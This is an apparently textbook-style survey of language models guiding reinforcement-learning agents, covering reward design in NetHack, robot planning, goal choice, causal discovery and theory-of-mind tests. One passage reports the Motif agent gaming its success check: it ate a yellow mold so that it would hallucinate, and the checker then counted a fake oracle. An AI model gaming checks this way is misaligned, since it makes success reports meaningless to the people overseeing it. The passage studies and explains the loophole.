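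### Motif: judging which events are promising

NetHack is a dungeon game with levels that differ in every game and hundreds of kinds of monster. On 10% to 20% of its screens, a short message such as "The door opens." describes what just happened. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave pairs of these messages to Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which, if either, was better for the player. They trained a small reward model on the choices, using the formula for pairwise comparisons given earlier, and that model then rewarded the agent as it played.

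The researchers set low rewards to zero to reduce noise, and shrank the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game, so that an agent would gain little by opening one door over and over. Llama 2 never had to read the map or operate the controls, but the messages came from games played by earlier agents that had trained for a billion steps to maximise the score. Motif needs a varied record of play, though that record doesn't have to include actions or rewards.

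An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon to collect gold and met monsters it was too weak to fight. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained experience and survived longer. Combining the two rewards gave the highest score. Many of the messages that Llama 2 rated highly, such as the one about the door, report events that tend to lead to progress later, so the agent gets useful feedback long before the score changes. Changing the prompt could also change how the agent played. A sentence favouring gold led it to collect 106% more gold, and one favouring combat led to 150% more kills.

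In the hardest task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added to the task reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never went past the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which makes the player hallucinate. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until that monster looked like the oracle, and the program that checks for success counted this as finding the oracle.

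This false positive was in the environment's own success check. The agent trained on the task reward alone didn't find the loophole. Adding Motif's reward let the agent survive for thousands of turns, and the two rewards together produced behaviour that neither was meant to encourage. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real oracle. When they stopped counting hallucinated oracles, Motif still performed well, though with a lower success rate.

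### Plans that a learner can correct

Work in robotics has since looked for ways to use a language model's suggestions without depending on their accuracy. A sensible plan may still fail because the arm hits a shelf, for example. In Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025), *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o plans the task once, before training. It breaks the task into picking things up and moving them, and lists different ways to do each. A simple controller moves the gripper in a straight line towards the next target, and a learner adds a correction:

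action = planned movement + learned correction

The learner also chooses among the listed options, favouring those it rates highly from experience so far and adding a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

One task was to put an open box in a cupboard without tilting it. The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o about the tilting rule, which appeared only in the reward. GPT-4o listed grasps from the top and the side, and horizontal and vertical placements. After about 50,000 steps in simulation, the learner preferred the side grasp and the vertical placement. In 15 trials on a real robot arm, the corrected policy succeeded 14 times, while the plan alone failed every time because the arm hit the cupboard. The method requires the objects' positions and has so far handled only simple shapes, such as boxes and drawer handles.

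Liu, Huang and Wu (2026), in *LaGO*, use a language model's preferred action as a prior. They start with Llama 2, in its version with 7 billion parameters, and train added layers on expert demonstrations so that the model can take in numerical readings and predict the expert's next action. A much smaller policy then learns by trial and error with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, while trying to reduce

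total loss = PPO's usual loss + β × (penalty for departing from the prior)

The constant β sets the strength of the guidance. When there is a fixed list of actions, the penalty is −log π(a), where π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing the suggested action a. The penalty is about 0.1 when this probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

Compared with plain PPO, LaGO raised average success from 15.1% to 27.2% in CLEVR-Robot, where the agent arranges five balls, and from 2.7% to 15.2% in Meta-World, where it controls a robot arm. In Meta-World, success rose from 2.3% to 23.3% on tasks that the demonstrations covered, but only from 5.7% to 8.2% on the easier new tasks and from 0.5% to 5.8% on the harder ones.

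Plain PPO had no demonstrations, so these gains can't all be credited to knowledge from text. The choice of language model did matter, since LaGO did clearly worse with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and sometimes fell below plain PPO. The trained Llama 2 prior did better than LaGO when it controlled the robot directly, although Liu and colleagues present their method as a way to use models that are too inaccurate for direct control. LaGO's advantage is a far smaller policy, with about 57,000 parameters. Its guidance stays at full strength throughout training, so a mistaken prior keeps influencing the policy even when experience contradicts it. The researchers suggest weakening the guidance as the policy improves.

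### Choosing goals by progress

In the worked example, the agent could raise the share of its rewards that are deserved by practising goals within its reach. In *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent for 3D virtual worlds, Google's Gemini model sets the tasks and scores the attempts. Gemini is prompted to set tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current state. But an agent that practises only what it can already do will learn nothing new, even though its rewards will be accurate.

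A language model that chooses its own goals may make this mistake. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Players chose which of six potions to attempt, learned the recipes by trial and error, and then took a surprise test on all the recipes. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed potions successfully more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they tended to repeat a recipe they had already found. These two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured the easier potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like people and scored almost perfectly on the test. Asking the models to act as human participants made little difference. The models played the game themselves, so the results may not apply to a model that advises a separate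 learner. They are still a reason to check such a model's suggestions against the learner's actual progress.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built an agent that measures its own progress. It predicts its chance of success at each goal and compares the current prediction with an earlier one:

progress = |current chance of success − earlier chance of success|

The agent mostly practises goals where this difference is large. Mastered and impossible goals both score near zero, and a goal the agent is forgetting scores high again. Trying every goal repeatedly to measure progress would take too long, so a small language model inside the agent makes the predictions. It learns which goals are similar, so success at growing one plant raises the estimate for others.

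The test world, Little-Zoo, is a text game in which the agent grows plants and uses them to raise animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible with the objects available, and only 0.1% involved raising carnivores, the hardest kind. After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without experts sorting the goals beforehand. A method given the experts' categories learned faster because it could set aside all the impossible goals as a group. Little-Zoo's rewards are always accurate, so the experiment doesn't test how MAGELLAN handles false ones. In principle, MAGELLAN should ignore some false rewards, because an impossible goal that earns a reward 9% of the time shows no progress.

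Newer agents built on a language model can choose their own activities with very little machinery. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of Eko, an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions described Eko as curious and easily bored but gave it no task. The island reset every hour for 30 hours, but the agents' written notes carried over. The agents built towers, climbed hills, tested how thrown objects move and invented versions of bowling and basketball.

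The researchers then gave each agent four tasks and compared it with copies that had no experience of the island. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, against two of the 13 new ones. Building that many required making extra blocks by throwing the rock hard, which nearly all the experienced agents had discovered. When the researchers deleted every mention of the technique from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, but its other scores didn't change. Six agents also found that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known. The notes also preserved mistakes. One agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers once the researchers removed the claim.

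### When a plain learner catches up

Klissarov and colleagues also tested Motif on simpler dungeon tasks, where the agent got a reward for reaching a certain level. When the target was the second level, Motif learned faster, but an agent with a novelty reward ended up with a higher success rate. When the target was the third or fourth level, agents without Motif never succeeded. Without this guidance, an agent can still catch up if it reaches the reward by chance often enough to learn from it. If it almost never does, it may not succeed during the experiment, while a guided agent may succeed some of the time.

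Eko's results fit this pattern. Experienced and new agents built single towers of similar height, perhaps because an hour was long enough for the new agents to learn how. In Crafter, practice matters a great deal even with guidance. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that two learners guided by language models scored 13% and 14% after a million steps and 28% and 27% after five million. Crafter is well suited to guidance because its rules match much of the knowledge already in language models. One version of the game runs 250 times as fast, which makes experiments of a billion steps practical, so saving a few million steps there matters little.

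An agent can also lose what it learned from a language model's goals when it moves on to a new task. In Crafter, Du and colleagues first continued training their agents on specific tasks, which worked poorly for every method, including ELLM. Training a new agent and letting the old one choose half of its exploratory actions worked better. With this approach, only ELLM had some success on all seven tasks.

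## Drawing on what the model knows about cause and effect

An agent that knows which goals are worth pursuing still needs to know how to reach them. Suppose an agent that runs a coffee shop notices that the shop is fuller on days when customers are more satisfied. It could ask a language model which of the two causes the other, or what will happen tomorrow if it hires a cleaner. It could also ask for the whole *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, here linking satisfaction, cleanliness, prices, customer numbers and sales. People have written a great deal about what causes what, so a language model often gets the direction right. A whole graph is harder, because the agent also has to know which pairs of variables have no direct link. To predict the result of an action, the agent also needs numbers, such as how much cleanliness affects satisfaction,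 and these usually depend on the particular shop.

### Why observation often can't settle direction

High places tend to be cold. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, use this as an example of a causal fact that a learner could get from either measurements or text. Suppose that half the towns on a list are high up, and that 80% of the high towns and 20% of the low ones are cold. If altitude causes temperature, the share of towns that are both high and cold is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But half of all the towns are cold and 80% of the cold ones are high, so a theory in which temperature causes altitude also gives 0.4. In general,

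P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

This holds for any two variables, so a longer list of towns wouldn't help. The two theories predict different results when someone intervenes. Carrying a thermometer up a mountain lowers its reading, but heating a town doesn't lower its altitude.

Two variables can be correlated even when neither causes the other. Zečević and colleagues cite data showing that countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates, with a correlation of 0.79. National wealth probably explains both.

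Statistical methods can determine the direction of some causal arrows by looking at more variables. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are generally unrelated, but either will stop a car from starting. Among cars that won't start, a charged battery makes an empty tank much more likely. This pattern appears when two arrows point to the same effect, so it reveals the direction of both. Many arrows aren't part of such a pattern, and the method leaves them without a direction. Other methods assume something about the form of the relationship, for instance that predicting the effect from the cause gives smaller errors than predicting the cause from the effect. They fail when the assumption is wrong.

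Anyone who reads the column headings "altitude" and "temperature" knows, without looking at the data, that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. Most statistical algorithms ignore the headings, but a language model can use them to infer the causal direction.

### Adding the model's odds to the data's

Choi and colleagues, whose island experiment appeared earlier, also combined the two kinds of evidence. They gave GPT-3 the names and descriptions of two variables, with a few worked examples, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two directions. For the evidence from data they used RECI, an algorithm that compares prediction errors in the two directions. The combined judgment is

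log-odds that A causes B = log [d / (1 − d)] + log [m / (1 − m)]

where d is the probability that A causes B according to the data and m is the probability according to the language model. Both have to refer to the same direction. The general formula in the paper gives the data's term for "B causes A" and the model's for "A causes B", so two sources that agreed would cancel out. The paper's description of the experiment states both for the same direction, as here.

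Suppose the data slightly favour the wrong direction, with d = 0.45, and the language model gives m = 0.85. The odds are 9 to 11 and 17 to 3, which multiply to about 4.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.82. Multiplying them assumes that the two sources make their errors independently, which is fairly reasonable here because GPT-3 used only the words and RECI used only the numbers.

The same arithmetic shows how many observations an agent needs to correct a mistake by the model. If the model gives the true direction a probability of only 0.05, the odds start at 1 to 19. The agent could then experiment by changing A and watching B. If each observation favours the true direction two to one, the odds double each time. After four observations they are 16 to 19, still against the true direction, and after five they are 32 to 19, in its favour. The agent would need ten observations if the model had given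 the true direction a probability of 0.001, and no number would be enough if the model had given it zero.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which are pairs of real measured variables where one is known to affect the other. In one pair, the amount of fine aggregate in concrete affects the concrete's strength. RECI alone chose the right direction 58.7% of the time, GPT-3 alone 83.5%, and the two together 84.5%. The best method that used only data had reached 83.3%. The collection has about a hundred pairs, so adding RECI to GPT-3 gained roughly one correct answer, and nearly all of the combined method's success came from the variables' names and descriptions.

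### Recall or reasoning?

The Tübingen pairs had been public for years when OpenAI trained GPT-3, so GPT-3's training text may have included the answers. Reproducing a test's answers because they were in the training text is called *memorisation*, and the possibility of it makes most of the evidence on this subject harder to interpret.

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan made the optimistic case for using language models to identify causes and effects. Experts who draw a causal graph rely heavily on what the variables mean. A language model can do something similar using the variables' names and descriptions, and so supply background knowledge that statistical methods lack. One of the paper's methods builds a graph by asking the model about each pair of variables in turn.

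Zečević and colleagues call language models "causal parrots" because, on their account, the models' correct answers about causes are recitations of causal facts in the training text. A theorem in the theory of causation associated with Judea Pearl shows that observations can't determine what causes what without causal assumptions. A model trained on text only observes, but the text contains causal conclusions that people have already reached. For example, a model can learn from an encyclopaedia that air gets colder with altitude, in the same way that it learns any other association between words. On this account, the model will recite a false causal claim just as readily as a true one.

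Recitation is less of a problem for an agent that needs a record of what people know. Zečević and colleagues themselves accept that a causal answer can be right however the model produced it. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) add in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones, so even pure recall would save work on the familiar part. The objection has more force when an agent encounters variables that nobody has written about together, because a high score on a published graph doesn't show how well the model will do on them.

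Sharma is also one of the authors of the 2025 paper, which tests how far GPT-4 had memorised the standard graphs. The paper measures success with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of proposed arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of true arrows the method finds. Asia, a popular test graph from 1988, uses eight variables and eight arrows to explain why a patient might be short of breath. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the dataset's name and the part of the graph covering two variables, it supplied the other six variables and all the remaining arrows. General medical knowledge could suggest many of the arrows, but probably not the exact list of missing variables.

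GPT-4 did much worse on larger graphs. Given the dataset's name and a list of its variables, it drew every arrow correctly for Asia and two other small graphs, but scored 0.44 on Child, 0.36 on Insurance and 0.49 on Alarm. It could list all the variables in Child and Alarm from the name alone, so a model can memorise a dataset's variables without memorising its arrows.

Srivastava and colleagues call for tests based on studies published after a model's training data end, and offer four causal graphs from such studies. They tried three approaches. The first, the PC algorithm, is a standard statistical method that starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated when some set of other variables is held constant, then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. In the second approach, a language model builds a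 graph step by step from the variables' names and descriptions. The third runs PC but keeps every link in the language model's graph and uses that graph's directions before working out any others. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Graph | Variables | PC | Language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
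| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The language model's method had scored 0.93 on Asia. Memorisation probably explains part of the difference, but the new graphs may also be harder. The five experts who worked on the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the graph includes any arrow that two of them accepted. Where the researchers had no real measurements, they simulated them from the experts' graph, so the data were guaranteed to fit the experts' opinion. The combined method did best on all four graphs, though its score for the bus delays was only 0.50 with a different statistical test. No method was useful on the graph with 63 variables.

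### Treating the model as a noisy expert

In this work, language models often propose too many causal arrows. Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, asked GPT-4o about every pair of variables in the Asia network. It found all eight true arrows but also proposed about eleven false ones, so only 42% of its arrows were correct.

Some of these errors may come from asking about only two variables at a time. Smoking can cause lung cancer, and lung cancer shows up on an X-ray. Someone asked only about smoking and X-ray results could reasonably answer that one affects the other, but the causal graph has no direct arrow between them because the effect passes through the cancer. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, therefore separate the existence of a link from its direction.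 In their system, several statistical algorithms propose links, and an expert, who may be a person or a language model, mainly settles directions on which the algorithms disagree. They simulated the expert in their experiments, and its advice helped only when it was right more often than chance.

Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, tried a similar division of labour with a real language model. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash five times which arrows a graph must or must not contain, and kept only those on which all five answers agreed. The advice could set the direction of a link the data supported, but it couldn't add a link. When statistical test results contradicted one another, the program dropped the least credible ones until the rest fitted a single graph.

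To make it unlikely that Gemini could recall a whole graph, Li and Russo generated random patterns of arrows, then searched CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web, for real concepts connected in the same pattern. Gemini's training text may well have included the individual claims, but almost certainly not the complete graphs. With five variables, the advice raised the average F1 score from 0.67 to 0.81. With ten it rose from 0.61 to 0.65, and with fifteen from 0.63 to 0.65. A method that used only the language model scored 0.63, 0.44 and 0.36 on the same three sizes. Even the modest gains on larger graphs may be overstated, because a language model with access to the true graph wrote the variables' descriptions.

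When most of the language model's arrows were wrong and the statistical evidence was good, adding the model's advice lowered the F1 score by 0.12 on average. The program treats advice that passes its filter as fixed and discards statistical results that conflict with it. When the model was given only names, the worst average loss was 0.013, so the detailed descriptions could mislead the model as well as help it.

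Verma and colleagues' system is slower to accept the language model's answers. For each pair of variables, the model chooses from a list of relations that includes uncertain directions and a hidden common cause. The system counts the answers as new batches of data arrive, and adopts a relation once its count passes a threshold, which is higher when the answers are inconsistent. With GPT-3.5, the system scored 0.67 on Asia, against 0.29 for the best method that used only the data. On Alarm, which has 37 variables, it scored 0.29 against 0.17. Like averaging in the house-price experiments, counting answers does little to correct mistakes that the model makes consistently.

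*DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from the descriptions, statistical tests check it for conflicts with the data, and GPT-5.2 then revises it. The researchers work for Causify AI, which is building the method into a larger system. On data from monitoring antivirus software, the method scored 0.82 under both ways of preparing the data, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 for the best earlier methods. On a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, it scored only 0.21, slightly above the best earlier result of 0.18.

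KaPatel and colleagues tested in several ways whether GPT-5.2 had memorised the published graphs. It couldn't complete distinctive sentences from the papers that introduced the datasets, or identify those papers from lists of variables. The published graph of the chemical plant labels its variables X1, X2 and so on. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 only those labels, its score fell from 0.21 to 0.07, which shouldn't have happened if it had memorised the graph. For a set of environmental measurements, they replaced the variable names with neutral labels and reworded the descriptions, and the score rose from 0.75 to 0.79. These tests make it unlikely that GPT-5.2 was recalling whole graphs. It could still have been recalling individual facts, such as the effect of sunlight on temperature, but that would be desirable for most agents.

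A model can also look facts up. In Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried to reconstruct two experts' causal graphs of how children with cerebral palsy walk. The researchers collected over 2,500 scientific articles and left out the two that contained the answers. For the energy that walking takes, giving the model relevant passages raised its F1 score from 0.55 to as much as 0.83, depending on the search method. For changes in gait, the passages lowered its score from 0.71 to between 0.48 and 0.63. An article may report a correlation or an indirect effect, which doesn't justify drawing a direct arrow between two variables.

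### Predicting the effects of actions

To plan, an agent needs a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Asking a language model for each prediction may take thousands of queries, and language models are often unreliable at exact bookkeeping and at estimating how likely different outcomes are. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan et al., 2026) instead used GPT-4.1-mini to help build a world model in advance. The agent then plans with this world model without querying the language model again.

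Suppose a pizza business buys a better oven. The purchase reduces its cash by a known amount and shortens preparation time. Faster service may also please customers and attract more of them, but the size of this effect varies from day to day. CASSANDRA handles the fixed effects with ordinary code, which the language model writes from a description of the environment. Separate functions cover what each action changes, what changes regardless of the action, and when an action is possible. The system compares the code's predictions with recorded experience, and the language model proposes repairs to individual functions. A repair must also improve predictions on other examples, which guards against fixes that suit only one case. In a simulated theme park, these repairs raised the code's accuracy from 86% to 94.5% at predicting whether an action was possible.

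For the variable effects, the system uses a causal graph with a small neural network for each variable. The language model suggests several starting graphs, and a search then adds, removes and changes arrows to maximise

score = fit to the data − λ₁ × (number of arrows / number of variables²) + λ₂ × log p(yes)

Here p(yes) is the probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the graph is consistent with the description of the environment. The middle term favours simpler graphs, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. The last term is a prior on the whole graph, just as GPT-3's log-odds were a prior on a single arrow.

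The researchers tested the graphs in a simulated coffee shop, where an agent sets prices and manages stock for 50 days. Each version of the agent played 36 times.

| How the agent modelled variable effects | Money after 50 days |
|---|---|
| Graph found with the language model's prior | 9,951 ± 820 |
| Each variable predicted separately | 4,853 ± 3,689 |
| Graph found without the prior, from a random start | 1,670 ± 1,475 |
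| Variables linked in a chain, in random order | 988 ± 698 |

The search with the prior found that satisfied customers increase the number of customers on the same day, an effect that wasn't in the description. It also added a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk.

All four versions predicted recorded days about equally well. Variables in the shop change slowly and move together, so a model can forecast them from one another without information about which causes which. Planning requires that information, because the agent changes some variables itself and must predict which others will change as a result. One graph earned ten times as much as the worst one, but a developer who checked only the prediction errors would have had no reason to prefer it.

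In the theme park, the agent has to build rides, hire staff and avoid bankruptcy. With CASSANDRA's world model, 95% of the agents survived all 50 days, compared with 29% when the system predicted each variable separately and 47% when it predicted them in a chain in random order. With a rival system that used a language model for its predictions, 27% survived, and each prediction took 222 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for CASSANDRA. The theme-park comparison doesn't include a version of CASSANDRA without the language model's prior, so only the coffee-shop results show how much the prior contributed.

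The agents also had considerable help. People had to sort the variables into fixed and variable ones, and they chose the six that the theme park's graph would explain. The coffee-shop agents used the real simulator for fixed effects, and a planner with access to the real simulator produced the theme-park training data. Both businesses follow economic common sense, unlike the Mars environment in a later section, which deliberately departs from it.

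### Causes that no text describes

Novel objects make it harder to succeed by recall. In one experiment by Yiu and colleagues, the task was to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, using a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is most closely associated with the sleeve, but the plant pot would work. The researchers asked 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults which object goes best with the sleeve, and separately which would solve the problem. Children chose the associated object 88% of the time for the first question and the useful one 85% of the time for the second. For adults, the figures were 85% and 96%. GPT-3.5, an early Claude and three other language models were nearly as good as people at choosing the associated object but much worse at choosing the useful one, and they tended to choose the lid for both questions.

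Yiu and colleagues also used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. The word is made up and the machine is unfamiliar, so memory gives a learner little help. Some versions of the machine need only one blicket, and others need two together. A learner who works out which rule applies can identify the blickets much faster, because the rule narrows down the possibilities for each block. Four-year-olds experimented with the machine, identified the blickets and used them to turn it on. The language models were given written descriptions of the children's experiments and struggled to answer questions about which blocks worked.

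The 2022 version of *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* includes the prompts for a related test. In one condition, the examples showed that a striped machine needed two objects and a dotted machine only one. The language model then had to decide which one a new checkerboard machine resembled. These tests separate learning a general rule from identifying particular blickets. The models tested are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

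Later research has tested whether language models share people's biases about causes. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that agents built on language models reliably worked out how a machine operated when any one blicket could activate it, but failed when the machine needed two. Adults have the same bias. Young children don't, and *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) cites earlier evidence that they do equally well with both kinds of machine when given enough information. One plausible explanation is that adults write most of the training text, and in their experience a single switch usually turns on a single device. If so, the models have learned from adults an assumption that is usually useful but fails on machines that work differently.

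A few well-chosen tests can correct the mistake. If two blocks light the machine together but neither does so alone, a single blicket isn't enough to light the machine. But an agent that assumes one is enough may test each block alone, see no light and conclude that none of them is a blicket. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines this kind of problem with a longer version of the task, in which a language model alternates between guessing and testing for 45 turns. This lets researchers measure *confirmation bias*, the tendency to choose tests that one's current guess is likely to pass.

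## Predicting what people believe, want and will do

The simulated coffee shop represented customers only as a changing number. An agent that deals with individual people must also consider what each of them knows. Suppose Mary takes a can of mouldy Pringles to a supermarket checkout. The agent knows about the mould, but Mary can't see inside the can, so she will probably buy it. An agent that predicted her behaviour without considering what she knows would expect her to report the mould.

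People make this kind of prediction with folk psychology, which assumes, among other things, that beliefs depend on what someone has seen or heard. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others *theory of mind*. Many stories in a language model's training text depend on who knows what, and strong models now usually identify a character's belief correctly. They are less reliable at using that belief to predict what the character will do or to choose an action of their own.

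### False-belief tests

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the *false-belief task*, in which a child hears a story about someone who is mistaken and says what that person thinks or will do. The belief has to be false because otherwise the child could answer correctly from the facts alone.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early dispute over whether language models pass such tests. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new tasks, so that a model couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them at understanding irony, but its training text probably included the published tests that the study used. Tomer Ullman altered stories so that the false belief disappeared. In one original story, someone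 finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. In many such pairs, GPT-3.5 answered correctly for the original story and wrongly for the altered one.

GPT-5 does very well on at least one demanding version of the test. A character believes that an object is in a blue container when it is in a red one. Adults who know where the object is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look in the red container, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% in every condition. GPT-4o's averages ranged from 43% to 77%.

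### Naming a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses short stories like Mary's to test whether a model that correctly names a belief also uses it. It asks the model whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The first question tests *explicit* theory of mind, the ability to name a mental state. The other two test *applied* theory of mind, the ability to use that state to predict or judge behaviour.

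The 1,147 stories cover ten everyday situations, such as buying second-hand goods with hidden faults. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators judged sound in every respect. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which could reveal the answer. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows some results from a later version of the paper, which added newer models.

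| Model | Names what the person knows | Predicts behaviour | Judges behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually called purchases like Mary's unreasonable, which would be right if the buyer had known about the mould. Guessing would give scores of about 50%, so it can't explain judgment scores far below that. None of the three models tested on a reworded question scored above 30%.

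A model can make the same mistake even when it reasons step by step. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would put safety first and call animal control. But nothing in the story gives the neighbour reason to suspect a snake.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found an even larger gap in a small open model. Llama-3.1-8B named the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Neither result is apparent from its overall score of 51.5%.

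The researchers then tried two simple kinds of help. One was a *reminder*, in which a program first asked the model whether Mary knew about the mould, then put that question and the model's answer above the question about her behaviour. The other was an answered example, a similar story with the correct prediction of behaviour.

| Model | Behaviour: no help | Reminder | Example | Judgment: no help | Reminder | Example |
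|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 26.2% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.7% | 62.0% | 60.5% | 74.0% | 85.4% | 45.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.6% | 74.8% | 73.4% | 3.1% | 17.6% | 26.8% |

The reminder improved every score. The example improved every prediction of behaviour but made Llama's and Qwen's judgments much worse. Combining the reminder with a little extra training on the example raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour to 69.7%.

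### Missing ability or unused knowledge

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. A model may lack some of the reasoning that connects beliefs to actions, or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it unless the prompt cues it. The reminder supports the second explanation, because it contains no fact about Mary that the model hadn't already produced. Results for a stronger model also support it. When Gu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same kind of reminder, the accuracy of its predictions rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and the accuracy of its judgments from 24.9% to 84.1%. With a reminder and a prompt to reason step by step, it averaged 97.1% over the whole test.

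A missing ability explains other results better. With a reminder, Llama's predictions were still only 13 points better than guessing. Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a test about how someone's beliefs and feelings change over five scenes. They gave the models a table of the correct mental states in each scene, but Llama's overall score was only 22.0%, compared with 19.7% without it and about 14% for guessing. If Llama had only failed to consider the beliefs, the table should have helped more.

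Saxena and colleagues leave the question open. If a model improves with help, the ordinary test underestimated what it can do, but the help may have supplied part of the missing skill. A model that still fails might succeed with a different kind of help.

SimpleToM's results are also harder to interpret because every main character is unaware of the important fact, so a model that always answers "no" to the first question gets a perfect score. Something like this may explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on that question while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. Showing a model an answered example may likewise teach it to pick whatever an unsuspecting person would do, without considering what the character knows. Stories in which Mary has read a warning on the shelf would expose both shortcuts, much as Ullman's transparent bag did.

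Scores also depend on how researchers collect the answers. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.4% on judgment in Gu and colleagues' study, where models wrote their answers, and 74.0% in Saxena and colleagues', which compared the probabilities of the options. The change in method may account for much of the difference. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, and even the size of the gap depends on the method.

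An agent's designer can use the reminder without knowing which explanation is right. The agent should first ask what Mary knows, then ask what she will do given that knowledge. General instructions work less well. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a system prompt that mentioned people's mental states raised the accuracy of its behaviour predictions only from 67.0% to 68.9%, and asking it to think step by step raised accuracy to 77.2%.

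The designer should also score the two answers separately, because a combined score doesn't show which step causes most of the errors. Suppose the agent names the belief correctly 95% of the time and, when it does, predicts the action correctly 80% of the time. It will then get both right 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the time, and most of the errors will come from the second step.

### Adapting to a partner

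A correct prediction about someone is useful to an agent only if it affects what the agent does. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that question-and-answer tests don't measure whether it does. Psychologists can use such tests on people because someone who expects an opponent to play rock will normally play paper. Researchers can't assume that a language model will act on its predictions in the same way.

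They call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to a partner *functional* theory of mind. By this definition, even SimpleToM's question about what Mary will do is a test of prediction. Riemer and colleagues measure adaptation by *regret*:

regret per round = (reward from the best play − reward actually earned) / number of rounds

In rock-paper-scissors, a win might earn 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best play earns 1 point per round. Random play averages 0, so its regret is 1.

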